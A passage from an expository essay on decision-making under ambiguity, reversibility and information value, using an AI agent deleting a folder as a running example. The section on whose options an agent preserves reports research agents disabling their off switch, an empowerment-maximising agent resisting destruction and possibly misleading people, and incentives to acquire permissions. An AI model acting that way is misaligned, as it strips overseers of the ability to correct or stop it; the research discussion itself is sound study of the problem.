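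Miao and Wang also follow the effect to its limit. Their investor gives a weight of 1 − ε to a best-guess distribution μ and leaves the remaining weight ε to any distribution at all. If each period brings a fresh draw and the project pays a lump sum, the investor buys when its value reaches x\*, given by

$$x^*-I=\frac{\beta(1-\varepsilon)}{1-\beta}\int_{x^*}^{b}(x-x^*)\,d\mu .$$

Here I is the cost and b the highest possible value. The left side is the gain from buying now, and the right side is the value of waiting for a better draw. Suppose the draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cost is 0.5 and β is 0.9. Without ambiguity, the investor waits for a value of at least 0.76. The threshold falls to 0.70 at ε = 0.5, and to 0.50 at ε = 1, where the investor knows nothing about future draws. For an investor this ignorant and pessimistic, waiting has no value, so it is optimal to buy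 whenever net present value is positive, which is the textbook rule that option theory was supposed to correct.

If the project pays a stream of uncertain profits instead of a lump sum, the investor still faces ambiguity after buying it. A higher ε then raises the threshold and delays the purchase. At ε = 1 the investor still follows the net-present-value rule, but now applies it as if every future profit would be the lowest possible.

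The model also applies to closing a business. A firm that is unsure about the future of its industry closes sooner, while one that is unsure what it could earn elsewhere closes later. If it is unsure about both, either effect can be larger.

A lump sum that arrives late is an in-between case. In Delaney (2022), *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, an investor is paid some time after committing. Ambiguity alone would make the investor commit sooner, and so would the lag alone if the investor expects the payoff to grow. But with a lag and enough ambiguity, the investor waits longer than with neither, because the ambiguity lasts beyond the decision. Deleting a folder is probably similar, because it may be weeks before anyone notices the missing files and the agent finds out whether it made a mistake.

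### Evidence from employee stock options

An employee stock option gives its holder the right to buy company shares at a fixed price until a set date. Exercising it early gives up the chance of a larger gain later, so holders face the same timing problem. Earlier studies disagreed about whether holders exercise sooner or later when the share price is more volatile. Izhakian and Yermack (2014), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options*, suspected that two kinds of uncertainty had opposite effects on when holders exercise.

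They used insider-trading records from 1996 to 2013 to analyze 63,244 option exercises by 19,192 employees at 3,006 firms. For every month in which an employee could profitably exercise a grant, they recorded the share of the remaining options that the employee exercised, which gave about 2.14 million observations. They measured risk by the volatility of daily share returns. To measure ambiguity, they used price changes over five-minute intervals to estimate each day's probability of a loss, and calculated how much that probability varied from day to day within a month. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.19.

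Employees tended to hold options longer when volatility was higher and exercise them earlier when ambiguity was higher. In an average month, they exercised 2.54% of the options they held. A rise of one standard deviation in volatility was associated with a fall of about 0.18 percentage points in this figure, and a rise of one standard deviation in ambiguity with an increase of about 0.07 points. Izhakian and Yermack found effects in the same directions when they looked only at chief executives, or only at the most volatile or most ambiguous shares.

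The ambiguity effect is small, about 3% of the average rate. The measure of ambiguity comes from share prices, so it may not match what employees believed. The study also left out every grant that nobody exercised during the period. That removes some of the people who waited longest, including any who waited until their options were worthless.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the simple account that these employees follow the unanimity rule with holding as the default. Under that rule, more ambiguity should make them hold for longer, because a wider set of models is less likely to agree on exercising. Instead, employees tended to exercise earlier when ambiguity was higher, which fits pessimism about the future share price better than inertia. This is evidence about what people do, and an AI agent's designers can choose a different rule.

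### The same folder under two cautious rules

The agent with the folder can be unsure whether the folder is disposable and whether it will learn anything by waiting. Suppose good records of similar folders fix q at 0.95, but the agent knows nothing about how quickly the owner replies, so its plausible set contains every r from 0 to 1. If it can only delete or wait, deleting now is worth 4.5 under every model, while waiting is worth 2.6 + 5r, which ranges from 2.6 to 7.6.

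An agent that follows the worst-case rule assumes r = 0, values waiting at 2.6 and deletes the folder immediately. An agent that follows the unanimity rule, with waiting as its default, keeps waiting because waiting is better under every model with r above 0.38. Both rules are designed for caution, but here following the worst-case rule leads to the irreversible step.

The worst-case rule can also favor waiting. If a reply is certain but q could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.95, the worst case is −89 for deleting and 0.8 for waiting, so the agent waits. As in Miao and Wang's model, the agent avoids the more ambiguous option.

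When one option is worth the same under every model, the worst-case rule is equivalent to the unanimity rule with that option as the default. The worst-case rule picks the other option only if its lowest payoff is higher, which means it is worth more under every model. With q fixed and r unknown, the default is deletion. A designer who adopts the worst-case rule to avoid arguing about defaults therefore still gets one, and it may be the irreversible action.

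The results on jobs and factories don't carry over unchanged to an agent that waits by default. For the investor whose project has risen to 150, buying now is worth 5, while waiting is worth 8 if the probability of another rise is one half and 4 if it is one quarter. The worst-case investor buys, because waiting could be worth only 4. An investor who follows the unanimity rule with waiting as the default waits, because buying isn't better under both probabilities. Widening the plausible set can only make it harder for this second investor to leave the default, whichever payoff the ambiguity affects.

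If the default is to do nothing, the unanimity rule lets the folder agent either delete now or wait a day, because both beat doing nothing under every model. The models disagree about which of the two is better. Bewley (1987), in *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems*, extends the theory to decisions over time and calls a plan maximal if no other plan is preferred to it. Deleting now and waiting a day are both maximal, so the agent's designers would have to add something to the rule to choose between them.

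Few economists have used Bewley's approach to study timing. Huang and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity*, note that most work on stopping under ambiguity considers only the worst case or the best case. *Optimal Consumption–Investment Problems under Time-Varying Incomplete Preferences* (2023) describes a similar pattern in research on saving and investment. Huang and Yu study a compromise that gives weight α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best. For the folder, waiting is then worth 7.6 − 5α, so the agent deletes now if α is above 0.62. More ambiguity-averse agents are also more eager to stop in Huang and Yu's own example, where they choose when to exercise an option whose volatility is unknown.

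### Waiting that never ends

The unanimity agent has the opposite fault, because it can let the opportunity to delete lapse without ever deciding to. Suppose the owner hasn't replied after a day, and each further day of delay reduces the gain from deletion by another 2. At q = 0.95, deleting is worth 4.5 on the first day, 2.6 on the second and 0.7 on the third. On each of these days, waiting is better under the models with high r, so the agent waits again. By the fourth day deletion is worth −1.2, and deleting without a reply is not worthwhile under any model.

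The agent could discard models that have predicted badly. Under a model with r = 0.9, for example, three silent days in a row had only a 0.1% chance. But if the agent discards a model only when the silence had a probability below 5% under that model, it would need seven silent days to rule out every r above 0.38, and the opportunity is gone after three.

Waiting ends if the evidence eventually brings all the models into agreement. Suppose that delay no longer reduces the gain from deletion, but each day of watching the folder's access log subtracts 0.05 from the agent's payoff. If the folder holds shared results, there is a 10% chance that somebody opens it on any given day. If it is disposable, nobody ever opens it. Each quiet day then raises q, the probability that the folder is disposable, in every model. Another day of watching is worthwhile until q reaches 0.995, when deletion becomes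 the better choice. A model that starts at q = 0.95 reaches this threshold after 23 quiet days, and one that starts at q = 0.10 reaches it after 72. The unanimity agent has to wait for the second model, so it deletes the folder after 72 quiet days.

This depends on every model treating the log as informative. Suppose one model in the set starts at q = 0.10 and predicts that nobody will open the folder until an annual audit. Under that model, quiet days are not evidence, so q stays at 0.10 and the models never all support deletion. Evidence can even widen the disagreement, which is called dilation.

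The agent may also be overestimating what waiting is worth. The value of watching the log under each model depends on the agent deleting the folder once that model rates deletion as safe. But the agent won't delete it while any other model rates deletion as unsafe. If the agent recognizes that it will never delete the folder, then watching loses 0.05 a day for information it won't use. Giving up is then better than watching under every model, so the agent should stop at once. Stopping avoids the daily loss but frees no space on the drive.

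An agent that plans for the worst case can also wait too long. In *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022) study a decision maker who pays to look for proof that one of two possibilities is true and can stop at any time to take an irreversible action. Watching the access log is a similar search, where the proof would be somebody opening the folder. At first, the worst case is that no proof exists and the search is a waste of money, so the decision maker plans to stop fairly soon. As that date approaches, the worst case becomes acting wrongly because the proof exists but hasn't turned up yet, so the decision maker keeps searching past the planned date.

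A decision maker who foresees this may stop early, at a random moment, to prevent the later delay. More ambiguity strengthens both tendencies and makes the stopping time harder to predict. *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017) uses a version of the worst-case rule in which plans don't change in this way. It finds that more ambiguity lengthens the search up to a threshold, beyond which the decision maker doesn't search at all.

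A deadline set in advance would stop an agent from extending its own search, and Auster and colleagues use a decision maker who can commit to one as their benchmark. The unanimity agent also needs a rule for what to do when the deadline passes, since its models may still disagree. In the first version of the folder problem, where q is 0.95 and only r is unknown, using the recoverable bin avoids this difficulty. At this q, the bin is better than waiting even if the owner is certain to reply, so every model supports departing from the default, provided that colleagues can get the folder back.

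## What makes an action reversible

Colleagues can get a deleted folder back from the bin only if somebody notices that it is missing, has permission to restore it, and does so before the system empties the bin. Researchers in automated planning have an exact definition of a reversible action, but it leaves out most of these complications.

### Returning to an earlier state

A planning program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. In the classical version, a state is a list of the facts that are true. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and it makes some facts true and others false. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action a uniformly reversible over a set of states S if a single sequence of actions π satisfies

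$$\pi[a[s]] = s \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in } S \text{ in which the agent can take } a.$$

Here a[s] is the state after the agent takes action a in state s, and π[a[s]] is the state after it then carries out the sequence π. The same sequence has to restore s for every state s in S.

A two-action example shows how strict this is. Suppose the only fact is whether a colleague has access to a folder, and access can be revoked only from someone who has it. Revoking access is uniformly reversible, because granting it again always restores the earlier state. Granting access isn't, because the correct undo depends on whether the colleague already had access. If they didn't, the agent can undo the grant by revoking it, but if they did, the grant changed nothing and revoking it would remove their existing access. The state after the grant is the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell which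 undo is correct unless it recorded the earlier state.

Reversibility also depends on the choice of S. Deleting a folder is reversible if a good backup exists in every state in S, and irreversible otherwise. Faber and colleagues mention that checking for an undo is hard in general. Even deciding whether there is a fairly short undo sequence that works in every possible state is NP-complete.

This definition gives a yes-or-no answer. It leaves out the time and resources needed to undo the action, and it assumes that the agent has permission for every step of the undo and that nobody else changes anything in the meantime.

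### Exact, costly and impossible undos

More recent work on language-model agents treats reversibility as a matter of degree. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes. An idempotent action, such as reading a file, leaves the world unchanged. A reversible action, such as creating a file, has an exact inverse, in this case deleting it. A compensable action, such as making a booking that can be cancelled for a fee, has no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable. An irreversible action has no remedy, or none that is practical. The term "idempotent" is slightly misleading here, because it normally describes any action that has the same effect done twice as done once, which includes deleting a file.

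*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes, from R0 to R4, and sets three requirements for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist. The actor must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. No outside party must have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log may satisfy the first requirement but not the other two.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a guard that searches for an undo before each action. A person first writes down, for every tool that changes something, which other tool would reverse it and how completely. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR uses these entries and the current state of the database to assemble a sequence π that would take the action back. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

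$$\phi(\pi)=\min_{u\in\pi}\phi(u).$$

An exact inverse gets a score of w, which is how confident the entry's writer is in it. A compensating step gets w(1 − ℓ), where ℓ reflects what the step fails to recover, such as a cancellation fee. POLAR blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence of these steps or if the score is below 0.80.

The three schemes line up roughly as follows:

| What an undo would involve | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Kang and colleagues |
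|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because nothing changed | Idempotent | R0, no effect | Not scored |
| Exact restoration | Reversible | R1, restorable | T1, or T2 if a stated condition holds |
| An acceptable substitute at a known cost | Compensable | R2, compensable | T3 |
| Help from other people, or open-ended effort | No separate class | R3, hard to recover | No separate tier |
| No undo exists | Irreversible | R4, irreversible | T4 and T5 |

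Moving a folder to the recoverable bin could belong in any of three rows. If the agent can take the folder out and nobody has missed it, the move is R1. If a colleague has already lost an hour looking for the results, restoring the folder doesn't undo that, and the move is at best R2. If only an administrator can empty the bin or restore the folder, the move is R3, though it would still count as reversible in the sense used so far because the administrator can undo it.

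Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, using six language models. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the models, but on retail tasks it fell for five of the six. A likely reason is that POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which are legitimate requests from customers who usually don't want the agent to keep the original purchase recoverable.

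It is also unclear how much the search for an undo contributed to POLAR's results. In a separate airline test, the full version raised the score by 0.080, while a version with no usable inverses, which blocked nearly every change, raised it by 0.087. POLAR does not run the undo sequences it finds, so a high score from POLAR is a prediction that recovery would work.

### Disagreement over the classes

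Waghmare and Sufi applied their scheme to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to other software. They classed 333 tools as R0, which means they change nothing. Of the other 203, they put 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1. If these draft labels are right, an agent that had to be able to restore the earlier state exactly would have few tools for changing anything.

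Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The disagreement was concentrated in the middle of the scale. Sufi agreed with 28 of the 34 sampled R0 labels and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but with only one of the 31 R1 labels. Sufi moved 15 of the other 30 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. An agent that defaults to reversible steps depends mainly on the R1 labels, where agreement was lowest.

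The review was not independent, because Sufi helped to write the paper and approved an AI system's suggestions in batches for 139 of the ratings. The result is weak evidence about which labels are correct, but it does suggest that the definitions leave room for interpretation, since many of the differences came from assumptions about who could see a change and who could reverse it.

The labels that tool makers supply are no substitute for the registry. They can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, for example, but there is no label for compensation. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the labels into the five classes, the results differed from the registry for 118 of 481 tools.

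An agent can sometimes make an action more reversible before taking it. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, a change to a private file can move to class R1 if the system first saves the earlier version and confirms that the save worked. If the save fails, the change keeps its original class. A message to outsiders stays in R4 even if the agent can delete the stored copy, because people may already have read it.

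An agent's earlier actions can also change the class of a later one. Once an agent has read data, the guard treats any action that could send data out as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. On recorded runs, the guard would have stopped all 29 harmful actions that could be traced to an attack, compared with 18 for a simple rule of asking before every write. It would have stopped the extra 11 only because it treats web requests as possible leaks.

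### Undoing a change that others have built on

Restoring a backup can do damage even when it recovers the earlier state perfectly. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, which a colleague sometimes edited afterwards, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's change. The outcome was the same for all four versions of the file they used.

| Colleague's later edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if the file is unchanged since | Merge the versions |
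|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In a different paragraph | Colleague's work erased | No undo, colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's work erased | No undo, colleague's work kept | No undo, colleague's work kept |

Let s be the file's original state, a the agent's action and b the colleague's later edit, so that the current state is b[a[s]]. Restoring the saved copy returns the file to s, as the planning definition requires. But the colleague wants b[s], the file as it would have been if the agent had not acted.

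The same problem occurred in a database. An agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the standard undo deleted the table along with the row. The database then matched its original state, so a check comparing only the two states would have passed. In Git, a system that keeps a history of changes to files, the undo command removed the most recent change from the history. By then that was the colleague's, so the agent's mistake stayed in place.

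Waghmare and Sufi designed these small tests to look for such failures, and the edits always came one after another. The tests show that an undo can erase later work, but not how often this happens in practice. Merging doesn't fully solve the problem, because if the colleague's new paragraph replied to the agent's, a merge would keep the reply and remove the paragraph it replied to.

A reversible step becomes harder to undo as people respond to it. If a folder spends a week in the bin, a colleague may create a new folder with the same name and start again. Restoring the old one then means reconciling the two. An agent that relies on reversibility should therefore tell people promptly what it has done.

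### Learning agents that keep options open

Before language-model agents became common, researchers tried to train a preference for reversibility into agents directly. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The designer can subtract a penalty for disrupting the surroundings, so that at each step the agent receives

$$r-\beta\,d(s;s'),$$

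where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the current state s has departed from a baseline state s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

A simple choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Any irreversible change then incurs the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a more sensitive measure in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*:

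$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\{R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\}.$$

R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already in state x, lower if x takes many steps to reach, and 0 if the agent can't reach it. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states. In one test on a small grid, a box blocked the agent's way. Under the simple penalty, the agent took the shortest route and pushed the box into a corner, where the box was permanently stuck. Under relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer route and pushed the box aside.

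The choice of baseline led to the same kind of error as restoring a saved file. When changes were measured against the starting state, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. It treated other people's changes as damage to prevent. Comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted caused a different error. An agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it broke, then put the vase back so that it would break and the world would match the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment and projecting both cases forward.

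Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

$$\text{penalty}(s,a)=\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Q_i(s, a) is the most reward that the agent could still collect for goal i after taking action a, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The extra goals can be random. Spilled paint gets in the way of many different goals, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue random goals will often also stay able to pursue the goal its designers wanted but failed to specify. In tests, five random goals were enough.

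In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli extended the method to larger, randomly generated worlds and found that a single random goal could be enough. In 2021 Grinsztajn and colleagues trained agents to estimate reversibility from the order in which observations tend to occur. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most work on language-model agents has consisted of tests for risky actions, while guards such as POLAR check actions from outside the model. These guards rely on people to write down what each tool does, whereas the earlier agents learned the effects of their actions through repeated trials, which are hard to arrange on a live company drive.

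### When the models disagree about the undo

An agent often doesn't know whether it can undo an action. Waghmare and Sufi tested whether reopening a closed browser tab restores unsaved text. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain form, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text from a richer editor. An agent that knows only that it is about to close a tab therefore can't tell whether it will be able to recover the draft.

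The folder agent has the same problem if the shared drive may or may not have a nightly backup. Suppose that wrongly deleting shared results costs 100 without a backup and 2 with one, as with the bin. If a model gives a working backup a probability of b, the expected cost of a wrong deletion is

$$2b+100(1-b)=100-98b.$$

At b = 0.9 the expected loss is 11.8, almost six times the loss when the backup is certain. If the plausible set contains models with b from 0.5 to 0.99, the expected loss ranges from 51 to about 3. Deletion is nearly reversible under some of these models and has an even chance of being permanent under others.

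An agent that takes all of its models seriously should call an action reversible only if the undo works under every one of them. In the planning definition, S must then include every state that is possible under any model. Almost no action would meet this standard, because no backup is certain to work. A practical version limits the added risk instead. If the designers will accept at most 1 unit of extra expected loss from a failed undo, b must be above about 0.99 under every model. If the stakes were a thousand times larger with the same limit, b would have to be above about 0.99999 under every model. Models that agree on whether a step is reversible may still disagree about whether to take it.

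The relevant b is the probability that the folder is backed up, given that it holds shared results. An administrator may have excluded temporary folders from the backup because most of them are disposable. Results that somebody saved there by mistake would then have no backup copy, even if the backup covers 99% of the drive.

An action can also destroy the means of reversing it. The coding agent in the September accident damaged the project's version history along with the working files. A model that included the version history as a backup would have been accurate until the agent acted. The agent's designers therefore need to ask whether a backup would survive the mistake it is meant to correct.

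POLAR's score hides this kind of disagreement. It gives 0.81 both to an exact inverse in which the curator is 0.81 confident and to a compensating step with a confidence of 0.9 that loses a tenth of the value. The first might fail completely, while the second probably works with a small loss. An agent that compares models needs the confidence and the loss as separate numbers. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme is closer to what the unanimity rule requires, because it treats an unrecognised tool as R4 until someone supplies evidence to the contrary.

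The agent can often resolve the doubt by restoring one file from the backup as a test, or by copying the folder somewhere off the drive, since a copy on the same drive would free no space.

### Whose options the agent preserves

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure what the agent could still do. This is a reasonable proxy for what people could still do with a vase or a box, but it is less reasonable for an off switch, which gives people an option by taking options away from the agent.

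Suppose an agent could end up in any of four final states, one of which is being shut down. If we know nothing about its goal, each state is equally likely to be the best one for it, so in three cases out of four it does better by staying on. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical work by Turner and others for a more general version of this conclusion, that most reward functions favor keeping more options open. Resources and permissions also keep options open, so the agent has a motive to acquire them for the same reason.

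One fair objection to the general argument is that designers don't choose goals at random, so a fact about most possible goals may be weak evidence about the goals that training produces. But this objection doesn't apply when designers explicitly reward an agent for keeping its own options. Cautious Deferral had a similar defect, because it favored keeping permissions.

Turner and colleagues tested whether an agent would disable its off switch in a grid where it would otherwise be shut down after two steps. An agent trained with relative reachability disabled the switch, as did one trained with a version of their own method that penalised only losses of ability. The agent loses nothing by disabling the switch rather than being shut down, so neither penalty discouraged it. The full method also penalises gains in ability, and the agent trained with it left the switch alone.

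However, the success was fragile and depended on the agent looking several steps ahead. With Krakovna and colleagues' discount factor of 0.996, and "stay switched on" as the only extra goal, disabling the switch gets a penalty of 1 in a comparison one step ahead and 250 in a comparison with actual shutdown. A version that learned without a model of its surroundings made only the one-step comparison and disabled the switch. Krakovna and colleagues add that penalising gains can discourage an agent from making useful changes, and that the protection failed in another test, where an interruption left the agent stuck in place instead of ending the episode.

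The alternative is to measure the options of the people the agent works for. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power in state s as

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_g(s)^2,$$

where C_g(s) is the probability that the person will reach goal g, discounted for delay. They consider 2 the natural exponent, though other values above 1 also fit their axioms. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes, reaches each of four goals with probability one half and has 0 bits. The agent doesn't need to know what people want, only what they could achieve if they wanted it.

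Such an agent has a reason to check before it does anything irreversible, because asking leaves the decision with the person for longer. In one model, a person gives or confirms a command wrongly 10% of the time and discounts each step of delay by 1%. The person's chance of getting what they want, after discounting, is about 0.89 if the agent obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. The agent therefore asks once and then obeys.

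The agent also mostly lets people pause it. But in most cases it disables a button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It does this even though the measure counts being able to destroy the agent among the goals. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the agent might mislead people about one another's behavior if false beliefs helped them reach their goals. So an agent that preserves people's options has no direct motive to protect its own, but it can still conclude that people are better off if it resists them.

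In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) addresses this kind of problem by handling the off switch separately from the general calculation. The agent has five objectives, weighted so that earlier ones dominate later ones: deferring to people, preserving their access to the switch, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The low-impact objective is a version of attainable utility preservation for an agent that can't observe everything. Nayebi proves that in a one-round model the best policy always waits for a person's approval and doesn't change the probability that the switch works.

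This probability is an average over the agent's beliefs, so the switch objective alone would not penalise an action that repaired the switch under one hypothesis and broke it under another, equally likely one. An agent with a plausible set should also check what an action would do to the switch under each model, since the models may disagree.

The agent's designers must also decide which people count. Yang and colleagues trained assistants in simulated grids to increase one user's influence over events. A bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions. They give the everyday example of a scheduling assistant that keeps a manager's calendar flexible by reserving scarce meeting rooms. The trained assistants tried to increase the user's options, so one that only preserved them might do less harm. Heitzig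 and Potham's measure covers everyone affected and gives the most weight to those with the least power, which should limit such trade-offs but can't avoid them all. For example, keeping every old folder protects the people who stored results there but leaves less space for others who need it.

In practice, whether a default is reversible depends on who can undo it. If only the agent knows where it put the folder, shutting the agent down makes the move irreversible, so an agent that values reversibility has a reason to avoid being shut down. Waghmare and Sufi's R1 allows this case because it requires only that the actor can restore the earlier state. The bin is a safer default if colleagues can see what is in it and restore the folder without the agent's help.

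## The value of information, and why a set of models may refuse it

Restoring one file as a test, opening a folder and asking its owner are all probes. If a probe has no drawbacks of its own, it can't leave an agent with a single set of probabilities worse off in expectation. This is a theorem, and it holds because the agent can ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. The guarantee can fail for an agent with a set of models, and an agent that follows the unanimity rule may even give something up to avoid learning the result.

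### Good's theorem

I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967, although Frank Ramsey had found an earlier version. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) introduces the proof with a bet on two urns. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y ten white ones. Somebody tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. The agent can take a bet that pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

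If the agent has to decide before it knows which urn the coin toss selected, betting has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the agent bets. If it learns the urn first, it bets on X and declines on Y, for an expected payoff of 1.5. The table shows how much each urn contributes to each expected payoff.

| | Urn X | Urn Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
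| Best in each column | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

An agent that doesn't learn the urn has to pick one row for both columns. If it learns the urn first, it can pick the best entry in each column, which is never worse.

The general proof follows the table. Write e for a possible result of the probe, and let v(a, e) be the part of action a's expected payoff that comes from the cases where the result is e:

$$v(a,e)=\sum_h \Pr(h \text{ and } e)\,u(a,h).$$

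1. Without the probe, the agent takes the action with the largest total. Call it a\*.
2. With the probe, the agent sees e and takes the action with the largest v(a, e).
3. For each result, the largest v(a, e) is at least v(a\*, e), because a\* is one of the actions available.
4. Adding up over all the results gives

$$\sum_e \max_a v(a,e)\;\ge\;\sum_e v(a^*,e)\;=\;\max_a \sum_e v(a,e).$$

The average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages, and it is strictly larger if some possible result would make the agent prefer another action to a\*. If urn X held eight black marbles and two white, and urn Y the reverse, the agent would still bet on X and decline on Y, but learning which urn it had would add only 0.1 to its expected payoff.

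The theorem is about what the agent can expect before it sees the result. In the first example, the agent is right to look even though it may learn that the coin chose Y, in which case its prospects fall from 1 to 0.

### What the theorem assumes

Information is free in Good's sense when learning it costs nothing and leaves the available actions and their payoffs unchanged. Bradley and Steele imagine someone who is deciding whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express* or go for a walk, and who is offered the chance to hear who the murderer is. Nobody charges for the answer, but it isn't free in Good's sense, because knowing the ending makes the book less fun to read.

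The guarantee also requires that the agent's actions not affect how likely each hypothesis is. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, note that it can fail in games for this reason. For example, a buyer who has read a seller's accounts may face a different price if the seller knows this.

Good also assumed that the agent is certain it will update by conditioning, so that its new probability for each hypothesis is its old probability given the evidence. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent unsure whether it will update this way can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information.

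The agent must also be able to tell what it has learned. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* describes an unmarked clock whose single hand points to one of four positions, numbered 1 to 4 in order. A look from a distance rules out only the position opposite the hand. If the hand is at 1, the look rules out 3. Suppose the agent then gives 1, 2 and 4 equal probability, without realising that only a hand at 1 would have produced this evidence. It now thinks an even number is twice as likely as an odd one, so it takes a bet on even that wins 0.40 or loses 0.60, and it loses. It would also lose at every other position, betting on odd when the hand is at 2 or 4. Without looking, it would have declined both bets and lost nothing.

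An agent with a set of models instead of a single one can meet all these conditions and still do worse by gathering information.

### The urn case

Now suppose the agent knows only that the two urns hold ten black and ten white marbles between them, with ten marbles in each. Let p be the chance of black in urn X, so that the chance in urn Y is 1 − p. The plausible set contains every p from 0 to 1. The overall chance of black is

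$$\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12\,(1-p)=\tfrac12,$$

whatever p is. All the models therefore agree that the bet is worth 1, and the agent should take it.

If the agent learns that the coin chose X, the chance of black becomes p and the bet is worth 4p − 1. If it learns that the coin chose Y, the bet is worth 3 − 4p. Either way, the bet's possible values run from −1 to 3, and the agent's single precise probability for black has widened to the whole range from 0 to 1.

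This is dilation, which *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) defines as inference that becomes strictly less precise regardless of what the agent learns. Whether it happens depends on the updating rule. The usual rule conditions each model separately and can produce dilation even though each model is updated correctly. In the urn case, the coin toss acted as a hedge because if X was a bad urn for the bet, Y was an equally good one, and the agent had an even chance of each. Learning which urn was picked removes the hedge without revealing whether that urn is the good one.

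An agent that follows the worst-case rule will pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning which urn the coin toss selected. If it doesn't look, it bets and expects a payoff of 1. If it looks, the lowest expected payoff of the bet is −1 whichever urn was selected, so it declines and gets 0.

*When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) describes a similar loss in forecasting. An agent knows how likely an event is, but doesn't know how some signal relates to it. Suppose the event has a 90% chance. An agent that ignores the signal predicts the event and is right 90% of the time. One that conditions on the signal gets a range of probabilities from 0 to 1. Under the worst-case rule it then guesses at random, so it is right half the time.

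### Why every model rejects the free probe

The unanimity rule also leads the agent to refuse the information. Suppose the default is not to bet. After the agent learns X, betting is better than not betting under models with p above 1/4 and worse under models with p below 1/4. After it learns Y, the threshold is 3/4. The models disagree in both cases, so the agent can foresee, before it looks, that it will keep to its default.

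The table gives the expected payoff of each complete plan under a model with a given p.

| Plan | Expected payoff | At p = 0 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't look, bet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Look, bet after either answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Look, bet only after X | 2p − 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Look, bet only after Y | 1.5 − 2p | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Look, never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

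The agent ends up in the last row if it looks and in the first row if it doesn't. Not looking scores 1 higher under every model, so the unanimity rule rejects the free probe, and would do so even if looking were the default.

Good's theorem still holds under each model taken alone, so the information never has negative value under any single model. An agent with only one of these models would look and then choose the best of the last four rows. For p between 1/4 and 3/4, the best choice is to bet after either answer, so the information is worth exactly 0. Outside that range, its value is positive and rises to 0.5 when p is 0 or 1.

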